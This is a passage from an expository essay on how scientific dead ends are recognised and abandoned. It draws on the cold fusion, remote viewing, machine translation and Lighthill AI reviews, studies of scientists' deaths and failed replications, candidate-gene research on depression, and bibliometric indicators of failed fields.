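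Hagelstein and four colleagues wrote a paper presenting their best evidence. Nine scientists reviewed it by mail. Another nine heard hour-long talks from six research groups on August 23, 2004, and then wrote individual comments. Nobody visited a laboratory this time. Because proponents chose the evidence, it was harder for them to complain that the reviewers had looked at poor experiments, but the reviewers also saw a favourable sample.

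The reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess heat, and those who accepted it typically found the evidence compelling. Others pointed out that a cell can give off extra heat for a while without producing net energy over the whole experiment. Some reported excesses were only a few percent of the power supplied, so a small calibration error could explain them. Most reviewers on both sides agreed that the effect was not repeatable and had not grown in over a decade of work. Langmuir, who gave most weight to how quickly a doubtful result became clear, would have recognized this pattern.

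The reviewers were less persuaded by the evidence for nuclear reactions. Two-thirds of those who commented on it did not find it conclusive, one was convinced, and the rest (five, if all 18 commented) were somewhat convinced. The proponents' main evidence was helium-4, which they said the cells produced in the right amount to explain the heat. But they had detected helium in only five of sixteen cells that were supposedly producing excess heat, and usually barely above background. Air contains helium, so a small leak could have produced a false positive.

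No reviewer recommended a special federal programme, and nearly all thought agencies should consider good individual proposals. The department acknowledged that calorimeters had become much more sophisticated since 1989 but described the conclusions as similar to those of the earlier review. Several reviewers thought more experiments of the kind done over the previous fifteen years would teach little. They were more interested in using modern detectors to look for particles from thin metal foils containing deuterium. Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021) summarized both reviews for an ARPA-E workshop, and the agency later paid for Karahadian and colleagues' ion-beam experiments, which found fusion in such foils. The reviewers had therefore identified a more productive direction, though the funding took most of two decades to arrive.

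Proponents did not take this second unfavourable review as a defeat. Beaudette (2005) stressed that half the reviewers had found the evidence for excess heat compelling, and Cold Fusion Now's *Did the 2004 US DoE review reject cold fusion?* answers no. They have a point about the heat, but an even split among 18 people is weak evidence for an effect that should be easy to demonstrate if it's real. New Energy Times (2005) thought the review had achieved nothing politically but had awakened commercial interest. Five years after the review, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technology Forecast* (2009) described research on the subject as increasing worldwide.

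### Remote viewing and the question of usefulness

Remote viewing is the supposed ability to describe a place one has not visited. The CIA ran a programme on it from 1972 to 1977, and other agencies continued the work. By the early 1990s the Defense Intelligence Agency was running the programme under the name Star Gate. In 1988 a National Research Council panel had found little or no support for remote viewing, but researchers carried out perhaps 50 to 100 more studies between 1986 and 1995. In 1995 Congress asked the CIA to consider taking over the programme, and the CIA first hired a private organization, the American Institutes for Research, to evaluate it.

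The institute chose two main reviewers who were likely to disagree. Jessica Utts, a statistician, had published favourable articles on paranormal research, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist, was a skeptic. David Goslin, the institute's president, coordinated the work and had also overseen the 1988 review, so the second review was less independent of the first than it might appear.

In a typical recent experiment, a viewer described a hidden photograph from *National Geographic*. A judge then ranked that photograph and four decoys by how well they matched the description. By chance, the judge would rank the hidden photograph first about one time in five. This design removed some flaws of earlier experiments, in which a sender travelled to a real place and the driving time might have given the viewer a clue.

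Mumford and colleagues reported that viewers had scored better than chance by a statistically significant amount. Utts thought the matter was settled. In her own report, she saw little benefit in further experiments meant to prove the ability existed, because people who rejected the existing data would not accept more. She wanted future work to find out how it worked and how to make it useful. Hyman did not accept that the scores came from a psychic ability. A score above chance shows that something other than luck was involved, but it does not identify the cause. The experiments had repeatedly used the same viewers, judge and photographs, so nobody could separate their effects.

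The CIA did not need to resolve this disagreement. Because the argument over validity was so heated, it had asked for separate judgements on whether remote viewing was scientifically valid and whether it was useful. To judge its usefulness, the evaluators interviewed the viewers, the programme manager and the intelligence officers who had requested the descriptions. The officers said the descriptions sometimes matched a target's general background but lacked the specific details they needed. None of the information had guided an intelligence operation.

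An effect can be statistically strong and still useless. Suppose a viewer's descriptions picked out the right photograph from a set of five in 250 of 1,000 trials, when guessing would average 200. Luck alone would produce a score that high in fewer than one in 10,000 such experiments. But anyone who relied on the viewer would still be wrong three times out of four, and an intelligence officer would not have a list of five possible answers to choose from.

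Mumford and colleagues advised against continuing to use remote viewing for intelligence, and the programme closed. The lack of any operational success was a good enough reason to close it, whether or not Utts was right. The timing probably mattered too, because the programme needed a new sponsor, and the CIA, which had already dropped remote viewing once, only had to decline to take the programme on.

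### Machine translation in 1966

ALPAC began work in 1964 on behalf of the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had funded machine translation research for about a decade, mainly to get English versions of Russian scientific papers. ALPAC counted about $20 million in spending on machine translation and related subjects. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American machine translation research received closer to $12 or $13 million, because ALPAC's total included foreign research, some linguistics and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

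The committee first looked for a shortage of translation and found none. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. At the US Air Force, human editors corrected the output of a machine translation system. This cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for an outside contractor, and took an average of 109 days per document. In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21 percent slower than those reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

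ALPAC concluded from this that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also printed recent samples beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and the 1954 sentences were easier to read. Hutchins considers this comparison unfair because the demonstration system handled only a small set of prepared sentences, while the four later systems translated ordinary scientific text and two of them were still experimental. One of those two was probably a forerunner of Systran, later a well-known commercial system.

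The committee was mostly right about the technology of its time. Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation project at MIT, told it that the output was useless without human correction and probably uneconomical with it. He thought a computer would have to understand a text to translate it well, and that nobody knew how to make one do that. In *Machine Translation*, published nine years after the committee's report, Locke (1975) still saw computers' inability to work out meaning as a basic obstacle. But ALPAC looked only at what the US government needed. Hutchins faults it for ignoring commerce and other languages, and thinks American research suffered while Europe and Japan kept making progress.

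ALPAC wanted some of the research to continue. It thought that linguists should use computers to test their theories, and its chairman, John Pierce, estimated that this work deserved $2.5 to $3 million a year. The Academy attached his statement to the report because some people feared that officials would otherwise cut computational linguistics as well. According to Hutchins, other scientists and the public heard only that machine translation had failed, and for years afterwards researchers kept quiet about their interest in it.

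Machine translation eventually became useful mainly through programs that learned from enormous collections of translated text, on computers far more powerful than any available in 1966. More money for the hand-written rules of the 1960s might not have produced useful translation much sooner, but it could have kept experienced people in the field, and nobody knows what they would have tried next.

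### Artificial intelligence in 1973

The chairman of Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI because the council was receiving more and more grant applications. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and warned that his report was only a highly personal view. The council published it with comments from four other scientists, some of whom worked in AI.

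James Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as programs that read printed characters, and category C was the use of computers to model the brain. He thought both had clear purposes, though he also saw many disappointments in them. Category B was the building of robots that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, which researchers justified as a bridge between the other two. He thought category B had disappointed most and had the weakest reasons for existing.

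In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy objected that these categories left out the field's main purpose. AI researchers wanted to understand how problem solving works in general, whether a brain or a machine does it. If one accepts that aim, category B needs no justification from the other two. The objection is strong because Lighthill judged research by its contribution to other subjects, which he found to be small.

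McCarthy nevertheless conceded that the field had been "only moderately successful" so far. He complained that many researchers programmed a computer to do something new and then published the result without explaining how the program worked. Others had invented a general scheme for intelligence and made predictions that failed. The two men therefore agreed on much of the field's record and disagreed mainly about what it implied.

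In chess, for example, Lighthill was disappointed that programs played only as well as an experienced amateur. McCarthy had bet £250 that they would do better by 1978, and he lost. He also expected that programs would need more than better searching of possible moves to reach master level. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, largely by searching far more positions than earlier programs could. Lighthill was right about the programs of 1973, but neither he nor McCarthy foresaw what would make later ones succeed.

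Lighthill's report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the research council, according to the archive that hosts it. Some research continued, but the next attempt at a major national effort came only in 1982, and led to AI being included in the government's Alvey programme.

### Whether the panels led opinion

In most of these cases, specialists had started to leave or lose interest before the panel reported. Cold fusion is the clearest example, since many laboratories had moved on before the panel's July draft. In machine translation, projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown's large project received no money after 1963. The two former translation researchers on ALPAC had become disillusioned. When Nelson (1967) described the report in *Science*, only a few American institutions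 still had projects. Some work continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

The panels had more influence on people outside the field, who lacked detailed knowledge of it. An official who wants to refuse an application can cite a panel's report, and so can a university that doesn't want to hire someone. Lighthill's report probably had the largest effect of this kind. Applications for AI grants were still increasing when he started, although he found widespread disappointment among the people he consulted. It is hard to say how much confidence would have fallen without his report, since poor results were also accumulating.

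None of the five reviews gives much reason to think a panel can change the minds of committed researchers. Utts and Hyman read the same studies and still disagreed. The withdrawal at Texas A&M happened during a panel's visit, but that group had only recently entered the field and could correct its own measurements. Since 1989, proponents of cold fusion had been ready to dismiss negative experiments as badly done, and a negative review was no harder for them to dismiss.

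### Telling a dead line from an early one

Panels are also poor at distinguishing research that will never work from research that is too early. When ALPAC reviewed machine translation in 1966, and when reviewers assessed cold fusion in 2004, researchers in each field had worked for more than a decade, promised a great deal and produced nothing of practical use. Machine translation later succeeded, but researchers still cannot reliably produce excess heat in cold fusion experiments.

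A lack of progress is stronger evidence against cold fusion than against machine translation. Human translators had already shown that translation was possible, and human beings that intelligence was possible. The open questions were whether a machine could do the same, by what method and how soon. Nobody had a comparable demonstration that palladium cells could produce heat by fusion, so a lack of progress there is also evidence that the effect does not exist.

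This would have been a good reason for funders in 1966 to separate the method from the goal. They could have stopped buying translation systems based on the existing methods while still paying for small projects that tried something else. The two cold fusion panels recommended roughly this when they opposed a special programme but left room for ordinary grants. It is a sensible partial answer to Feyerabend's dilemma about cutting off degenerating programmes. But neither panel set any money aside, and a proposal on a discredited subject can easily lose to one on a respectable subject. Such proposals may therefore go unfunded unless someone reserves a small budget for them.

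## Statistical studies: what deaths, failed replications and large samples do to a field

The history of a single field rarely shows what ended it, because the possible causes tend to occur together. In cold fusion, failed replications, hostility from physicists and official advice against funding all came within four months in 1989, and there is no way to test what would have happened without one of them.

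A natural experiment comes closer to showing cause. In a natural experiment, an event affects some fields and not others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. If the affected fields then change and similar fields do not, the event probably caused the change. The sudden death of a leading scientist is such an event, because scientists whose ideas are failing are no more likely than others to die suddenly. Failed replications and budget cuts are much less random, so the evidence about their effects is weaker.

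### 452 deaths

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to research in the life sciences after a prominent scientist died. It began with 12,935 elite scientists, chosen for large grants, heavy citation, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their average age at death was 61, and 41 percent died suddenly.

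The researchers then defined each star's field. They took every paper from the star's last five years on which he or she was the last author, the position that laboratory heads normally take in the life sciences. For each one, the PubMed database supplied a list of similar papers, based on titles, abstracts and subject keywords, and the researchers treated that list as a "subfield". The method ignores who cites whom and who works with whom, which matters because the study was trying to measure changes in both. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 qualifying papers and therefore 12 subfields. One of them, on how yeast forms spores, contained 72 related papers. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in total.

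Each subfield also needed something to compare it with. Azoulay and colleagues looked in the same journal and year for papers by stars who were still alive, and kept those with a similar number of authors, a similar number of citations and a star within five years of the same age. Herskowitz's spore paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C. This gave 31,142 control subfields. The basic comparison is:

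effect = (papers after ÷ papers before, in the dead star's subfield) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, in the control subfields) − 1

The actual calculation also adjusted for the calendar year and the age of the subfield. Suppose output fell from 100 papers to 70 in the control subfields and from 100 to 76 in the dead star's subfield. The effect would be 76 ÷ 70 − 1, or about 8.6 percent. This is an increase only relative to the controls, since activity in both groups was, on average, already falling by the time of the death.

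After a star died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the controls, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers before the death, so the total rose by about 5.2 percent, though the margin of error just includes no change. The American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) puts the overall growth at about 7 percent and quotes Azoulay as saying, "It's not a revolution." Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, followed much the same pattern as papers. Both effects grew over the years after the death and neither was visible before it, as one would expect if the death was the cause.

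In the study, collaborators' output shrank after key scientists died, but the subfields as a whole did not shrink. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, a 2025 paper that tests a similar idea on fiction, wrongly describes the study as finding that the subfields collapsed.

### Who moved in, and where they stayed out

Most of the growth after a star's death came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals. These newcomers were usually established researchers from other areas and seldom beginners, so they were not quite the new generation the proverb describes.

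They wrote about the subfield's mainstream questions but drew on different and more recent literature. Nearly all the growth was in papers that cited nothing from within the subfield. Papers that later ranked in the top 1 percent by citations increased the most, by about 38 percent, while those in the bottom quarter showed no measurable increase.

Only three of the 452 stars had served on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals, so few held posts that would have let them keep outsiders out. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead put off by the prospect of challenging someone so eminent. After a star's death, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent where the star had been cited more than the median for the group, and by less than 4 percent where the star had been cited less.

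Entry was weaker, even after the star had died, in subfields where researchers agreed closely on questions and methods, where they mostly wrote papers with one another, or where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, wrote many editorials or held a large share of the funding. The differences run in the same direction on every measure, but many are too small to be statistically reliable. They are also only correlations, since the deaths did not determine which subfields were close-knit. If the differences are real, they fit the insulated cold fusion community, which could lose Fleischmann without changing much.

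Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin reported two further results in the working paper they issued in 2015, before the journal version, and revised in 2018. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other areas. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. It was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age, so the study is a poor guide to what happens when an elderly champion of a theory retires. But the effect was largest where the star's subfield had been losing momentum.

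None of this shows that a scientist's death helps a field abandon false ideas. The study measured whether new people came in, and had no data on whether the dead scientist had been right. Azoulay and colleagues say explicitly that the newcomers' results need not have contradicted earlier work. They checked this indirectly by looking at whether later papers cited the newcomers alone or together with the older work, and found no sign that the subfields had been radically disrupted. Testing whether deaths help end errors would require a sample of claims that turned out to be false and a record of how many people still believed each one before and after its main defender died. The study does support the narrower claim that prominent people can keep others from trying a different approach even if they do nothing to stop them. This may prolong a dead end by depriving it of competition.

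### Planck's remark and its tests

The study's title comes from a shortened version of a remark by the physicist Max Planck. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ...", not because it convinces them. His own experience was a weak example of this. By his account, his early work on the second law of thermodynamics was generally accepted after little more than ten years, partly through the work of Ludwig Boltzmann, who was fourteen years older than he was.

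In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (the economist who later studied the careers of polywater researchers) tested the idea by recording when British scientists accepted evolution in the decade after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. Among those who had accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how soon they did. Those who still held out after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than the rest. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, gives the sample as 78 scientists and reports only that age had no influence, omitting the finding that the holdouts were older.

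Opinion in geology shifted even faster. Most geologists still rejected the idea that continents move in the early 1960s, but the great majority had accepted it by the early 1970s. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, Peter Messeri (1988) used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each began to work on that assumption. The few who did so by 1963 had careers that were on average nineteen years longer than those of their colleagues. Younger scientists were quicker to adopt the theory only after evidence from the sea floor and seismology had made it respectable in 1966 and 1967. The usual explanation is that senior scientists had secure jobs and could risk being wrong.

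These tests are biased because they all concern theories that won. No sample would include a good idea that older scientists had successfully suppressed. Accepting a new truth also differs from giving up an old error, although for evolution and continental drift the two largely coincided. Still, the results suggest that turnover among scientists has more to do with the final disappearance of a belief than with its decline. Most scientists who change their minds do so within a decade, whatever their age, and those who still hold the old belief after that are disproportionately old. Blondlot would fit this description, as would the scientists still measuring excess heat at home.

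Studies with much larger samples do find that age matters for what researchers work on. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which covers nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, finds that younger researchers' papers are more likely to build on new ideas. Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to try new ideas, so seniority can help as well as hinder. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning, argues that established researchers' position and influence often matter more than their age.

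The largest study so far appeared in *Science* in May 2026. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, Cui and colleagues followed the careers of 12.5 million scientists. They called a paper disruptive if later work cited it without also citing the older research behind it, and found that scientists write fewer such papers as they age. Scientists' references also get older, by about one month for each year of a career. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their first publication. When Cui and colleagues compared preprints with the published versions, they also found signs that older reviewers had pushed authors towards older references.

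One month a year is not much, adding up to a little more than three years over a forty-year career. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) also criticizes the study's nearest thing to a natural experiment, a comparison of Britain with the United States, which ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994. The comparison found a difference of about three months in the age of references. The critique objects that this comparison assumes the change in the law made the American research population older. It adds that references have long been getting older in both countries, and that the study's database omits many older references, which distorts the data for the early years. In any case, a paper that is disruptive in this sense can be completely wrong.

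### Citations after a failed replication

The ideal way to find out what a failed replication does would be to pick published findings at random, repeat the experiments and see what happens to the ones that fail. Psychologists came reasonably close in 2015, when a large collaboration reported attempts to replicate 100 studies published in three journals in 2008. The collaborators had not picked the studies for being already in dispute.

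Paul von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, compared citations to 98 of these papers before and after 2015. Papers whose results failed to replicate lost only 5 to 9 percent of their citations relative to those whose results held up, a loss not statistically distinguishable from zero. A paper that would otherwise collect 20 citations a year would lose one or two. Under 3 percent of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt.

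In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More than Replicable Ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy combined that project with similar ones on economics experiments and on social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had on average collected 153 more citations than those whose findings replicated. This gap existed before the replications, perhaps because reviewers are less demanding of surprising results, which also attract more attention. The gap did not close afterwards, and only 12 percent of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

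People citing these papers may not have known about the failed replications. The psychology project reported all its replications in one article, which a reader looking up a single old experiment could easily miss. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) studied four well-known psychology findings for which this excuse is much weaker, because prominent replications across many laboratories had strongly contradicted them. They read later papers to see how each original finding was cited. After the replications, favourable citations declined a little and unfavourable ones rose a little. Most papers that cited the original did not mention the replication. Of those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, about half offered some defence of the original.

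Four cases are very few, and Hardwicke and colleagues chose them for being clear-cut. Still, the three studies agree, and they seem to contradict the history of N-rays and polywater, where failed replications and hostile analyses led researchers to abandon the field within a few years. This is probably partly because citations are a bad measure of abandonment. Many authors cite a famous experiment in their introduction but don't depend on it, so they have little reason to check whether it holds up. A researcher who wants to build a year's work on an effect has a strong reason to check, and may quietly drop the subject after failing to find it, which would hardly change the citation counts. The number of new experiments that rely on the effect would be a better measure.

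Formal retraction has a clearer effect. Azoulay, Furman, Krieger and Murray (2015), in *Retractions*, studied more than 1,100 retracted papers and earlier, unretracted papers on closely related subjects. Citations to the related papers fell by 5 to 10 percent and did not recover, and new papers and funding in the area also declined. The effect was larger for retractions involving misconduct than for those following honest mistakes. This is a little discouraging, since an honest mistake in a central result may be at least as good a reason as misconduct to doubt related work.

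### Candidate genes for depression

Depression research pursued one dead end for years despite failed replications, until very large samples made the case against it overwhelming. In the 1990s, researchers could read only a few genes at a time, so they chose candidates whose function seemed relevant. An obvious one was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. *Influence of Life Stress on Depression* (Caspi et al., 2003) reported that, among 847 young New Zealanders, those with a short version of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events such as losing a job. The result seemed plausible and humane because it linked depression to both genes and circumstances, and it became very influential.

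Later results were inconsistent. *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Research in Psychiatry* (Duncan and Keller, 2011) found that 96 percent of studies testing a new interaction had positive results, compared with 27 percent of replication attempts. A gap that large suggests that researchers published tests of new interactions mainly when the results were positive.

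It was also easy to get a positive result by accident, because a researcher could choose among several genes, kinds of stress and definitions of depression. With 20 independent combinations and no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent threshold is 64 percent. Supporters could also excuse every failed replication, because it had nearly always measured stress in some other way or used people of a different age. Supporters of cold fusion had similarly blamed failures on poor loading.

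The samples were far too small as well. If 15 percent of people without some gene variant become depressed, and 15.5 percent of people with it do, a study needs about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Most candidate-gene studies had hundreds or a few thousand. Averaging many such studies did not solve the problem, because any bias in which studies were published also biased the average.

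In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression Across Multiple Large Samples* (2019), Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression. According to Ed Yong's article in The Atlantic, *A Waste of 1,000 Research Papers* (2019), these genes had been the subject of more than 1,000 papers on depression alone. Border and colleagues registered their analyses in advance and used samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty, so defenders of the earlier findings could not easily blame the result on the choice of either. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants was associated with depression, alone or in combination with adversity. As a group, the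 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. They also showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain the result.

This was close to a decisive test, because samples of this size would almost certainly have detected effects anywhere near as large as the early papers claimed. The comparison with other genes also served as a rough negative control.

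By 2019, however, many geneticists had already moved to a better method. A genome-wide association study tests about a million variants at once, without guessing which ones matter, and accepts a result only if it passes a threshold roughly a million times stricter than the usual one. For some years this looked like another dead end for depression. *A Mega-Analysis of Genome-Wide Association Studies for Major Depressive Disorder* (2013) compared about 9,000 patients with a similar number of healthy people and found no variant that passed the threshold. Supporters said the samples were still too small. This sounded like an excuse, but it implied that larger samples would reveal associations, and they did. In 2018 a study with about 135,000 cases found 44 regions of the genome associated with depression, and one in 2025 reported 697 associations.

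Both groups of researchers protected their programme after a failure. The geneticists' adjustment led to a prediction about larger samples, while each new candidate-gene excuse covered only the result that had prompted it, a pattern Lakatos associated with degenerating programmes. The episode also supports his view that scientists mostly leave such programmes because a better one attracts them. Researchers could keep studying the genetics of depression while switching to a better method.

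Journals helped to discourage the old kind of study by raising their standards. In 2012 the editor of *Behavior Genetics* announced that the journal would expect candidate-gene studies to have adequate samples, correct for the number of tests, and normally include a direct replication of any new finding. Nobody can tell how many researchers changed methods because of this policy, since the better method was spreading at the same time. In 2019 Border and colleagues still described interest in candidate genes as strong, and papers on the serotonin transporter gene and depression have continued to appear since then. A group with a few hundred patients and no access to a huge database can still do a candidate-gene study cheaply and publish it.

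### What money can and cannot move

If a funder stops paying for a subject, its researchers have to find other money or another subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Kyle Myers, 2020) estimates how readily scientists change subject. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for topics it wants more research on, and Myers compared those topics with the earlier work of the scientists who applied. Scientists mostly applied for money close to what they already did, and the NIH had to offer a good deal more to get them to move even a small distance.

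These switching costs are at least partly practical. A new topic requires new techniques, equipment and contacts, and a scientist who moves starts with no reputation in it. These obstacles help to explain why scientists stay in a failing line of research while it still has some funding. But Myers studied offers of extra money, and a scientist who turns down such an offer might still move quickly once the existing grant ends.

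There is little direct evidence about the effects of funding cuts. Funders mostly cut research that already looks unpromising, so when researchers then leave, it is hard to tell whether they left because of the cut or for the same reasons that led to it. The cleanest case is a cut made for reasons unrelated to scientific results. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 percent short of what it would have been without the policy. Most of the shortfall came in the first two or three years. Output then recovered, led by researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners.

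This is roughly the pattern one would expect when a funder withdraws. The policy restricted funding rather than ending it, and it persuaded no one that stem cells were uninteresting. Most biologists thought the field had a great future, so other funders had good reason to step in. A dead end that lost its main funder would probably recover less, although cold fusion found new backers several times with much weaker results.

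## Publication records: growth, collaboration and citation in failed fields

Nearly every field leaves a publication record, but few have natural experiments or samples of 400,000 people. If dead ends left recognisable traces in their papers, a funder could spot a dead end without waiting for a decisive test. Researchers have looked for them in how fast a literature grows, who writes papers with whom, and how many independent teams support a claim.

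### Six indicators, tested on polywater and cold fusion

Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, studied what he called failed information epidemics, in which an exciting discovery quickly attracts researchers but interest then fades without leaving a lasting specialty. He tested six indicators from earlier descriptions of fast-growing fields on 299 polywater papers (1962–1974) and 909 cold fusion papers (1989–2001). All the papers came from journals in the Science Citation Index, and he mostly used the index as a whole to represent normal science.

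| Proposed indicator | How he measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few founding papers | Present or absent | Distinctive: five for polywater, two for cold fusion |
| Rapid rise and fall in authors | Each year's share of the total, against the index | Distinctive |
| Several disciplines | Subject areas of the journals | Distinctive: no area had much over 40 percent of the papers |
| Rapid rise and fall in papers | Each year's share of the total, against the index | Distinctive |
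| Mostly short reports in fast journals | Papers in fast journals against papers in regular ones | Mixed: true in three polywater years, never for cold fusion |
| More authors per paper | Yearly average, against the index | Not distinctive |

The four distinctive indicators are less informative than they seem. Ackermann called the presence of founding papers "almost tautological", since a boom needs something to start it. The numbers of authors and papers rose and fell together, and he suggested that future studies count only papers. He had no data on the number of disciplines in normal fields and assumed that more than half of their papers fall in one subject area.

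That result also depends on how one draws the categories. A third of the polywater papers appeared in general science journals, which belong to no discipline. Of the other 199, about 59 percent were in "chemistry" or "physical chemistry". Anyone who counted these two categories as one subject would conclude that chemists dominated the field.

This leaves the rise and fall in papers, which is certainly dramatic:

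| Polywater | Papers | Cold fusion | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 14 | 1989 | 179 |
| 1969 | 40 | 1990 | 239 |
| 1970 | 89 | 1991 | 115 |
| 1971 | 94 | 1992 | 79 |
| 1973 | 13 | 1994 | 41 |
| 1974 | 4 | 1995 | 30 |

The number of polywater papers fell by 71 percent, from 94 in 1971 to 27 in 1972. The number of cold fusion papers fell by about half between 1990 and 1991. Both drops were far too fast to be explained by younger researchers replacing older ones. The counts don't show whether failed replications or a loss of funding caused the drops.

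Polywater papers peaked in 1971, the year after chemists published analyses showing the impurities, and cold fusion papers peaked in 1990, the year after most physicists rejected the claim. Papers take months to appear, and the totals include failed replications as well as confirmations, so someone looking only at the totals would have seen a growing field after its central claim was already in serious trouble.

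Journal counts are also unreliable where a funder would most need them, because they make an insulated community that publishes mainly in its own proceedings look much smaller than it is. Ackermann's cold fusion data came from a bibliography by the chemist Dieter Britz, which lists only seven items outside journals for 1993 and 1994 combined, although the Maui conference in December 1993 had more than 150 papers.

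Citations would not have exposed polywater either. Ackermann's earlier study, *Bibliometrics of a controversial scientific literature* (2005), found insignificant self-citation and few uncited papers.

### Do healthy fields also boom and shrink?

Ackermann compared failed fields with science as a whole, which does not address Bauer's objection that sound fields might rise and fall in the same way. Science as a whole grows fairly steadily, so any fashionable subject will look abnormal beside it. The right comparison is with fields that boomed and turned out to be sound.

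Bauer was probably right about the boom, because the literature Ackermann reviewed describes founding papers and a preference for fast journals in the first two years of research on pulsars, which are real. Ackermann also treated successful and failed epidemics as starting the same way. They differ in whether people keep publishing, but by the time a funder can see that publishing has stopped, little research remains to cut.

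*Fullerene and cold fusion* (John and Fritsche, 2013) makes a more suitable comparison, between cold fusion and fullerenes, to look for patterns that might separate normal from pathological science. Fullerenes are cage-shaped carbon molecules. Harold Kroto and his colleagues reported the first in 1985, four years before the Utah announcement of cold fusion. Both subjects began with a startling claim from a small group of well-regarded scientists. Fullerene research grew rapidly only after 1990, when physicists found a way to make the molecules in bulk that other laboratories could follow, whereas cold fusion papers multiplied before anyone had a reliable method.

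This suggests asking whether a field grew before or after outsiders had a method they could use, though one success and one failure differ in too many ways to establish a rule. The pair also illustrates how little a scientist's citation total reveals about a particular claim. According to Chemical & Engineering News' *New types of journal metrics grow more influential in the scientific community* (2008), Kroto was once the second most cited chemist in Britain, behind Martin Fleischmann.

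These studies largely do not test Bauer's guess that healthy fields also shrink. It is plausible, since researchers may leave a subject after answering its main question or after a neighbouring field absorbs it. A field's steep decline therefore does not show that researchers were wrong to enter it.

### When a field's authors join up

Another group of studies examines who writes papers together rather than how many papers are published. In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together.

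Suppose ten researchers study the same topic in two groups of three and two pairs, and each group has written one paper together. If a line joins every two researchers who have written a paper together, the network has eight lines, and its largest cluster contains 3 researchers. Then one member of a pair writes a paper with someone from the first trio, and the other member writes one with someone from the second trio. The network now has ten lines, and its largest cluster contains 8 researchers. A cluster that includes most of a field's authors is called a giant component, and a few collaborations can create one suddenly.

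Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, found that a giant component formed in all nine fields they examined, from cosmic strings to nanotechnology. It appeared when the network had 18 authors in H5N1 influenza research and 6,285 in sustainability science. They compared the change to boiling, which happens at different temperatures in different liquids but follows the same mathematics near the boiling point. They attribute it to shared questions, concepts and methods, which allow researchers to collaborate widely.

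None of those nine fields had failed, so the 2015 paper cannot show what happens in a dead end. The evidence on that comes from earlier work. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, had compared seven successful fields with cold fusion, using 871 cold fusion papers by 1,637 authors. They fitted each network to the formula:

number of lines = A × (number of authors)^α

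Here A is a constant for each field. If α is 1, the number of lines grows in proportion to the number of authors, and the average number of collaborators stays the same. If α is above 1, the network becomes denser as it grows. For cosmological inflation α was 1.38, so doubling the number of authors raised the average number of collaborators by about 30 percent. For research on prions it was 1.12, an increase of about 9 percent. For cold fusion it was 0.99 ± 0.02, and no giant component ever formed.

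The journal version, *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, states that "Pathological fields, seemingly, never undergo this transition", but they had studied only one such field. Research on H5N1 influenza, a real virus, came close to the same result, with an α of 1.05. Quantum computing did not become denser before about 1994 either, though it was growing slightly. A funder applying this test in 1993 would have had much the same reason to drop quantum computing as to drop cold fusion.

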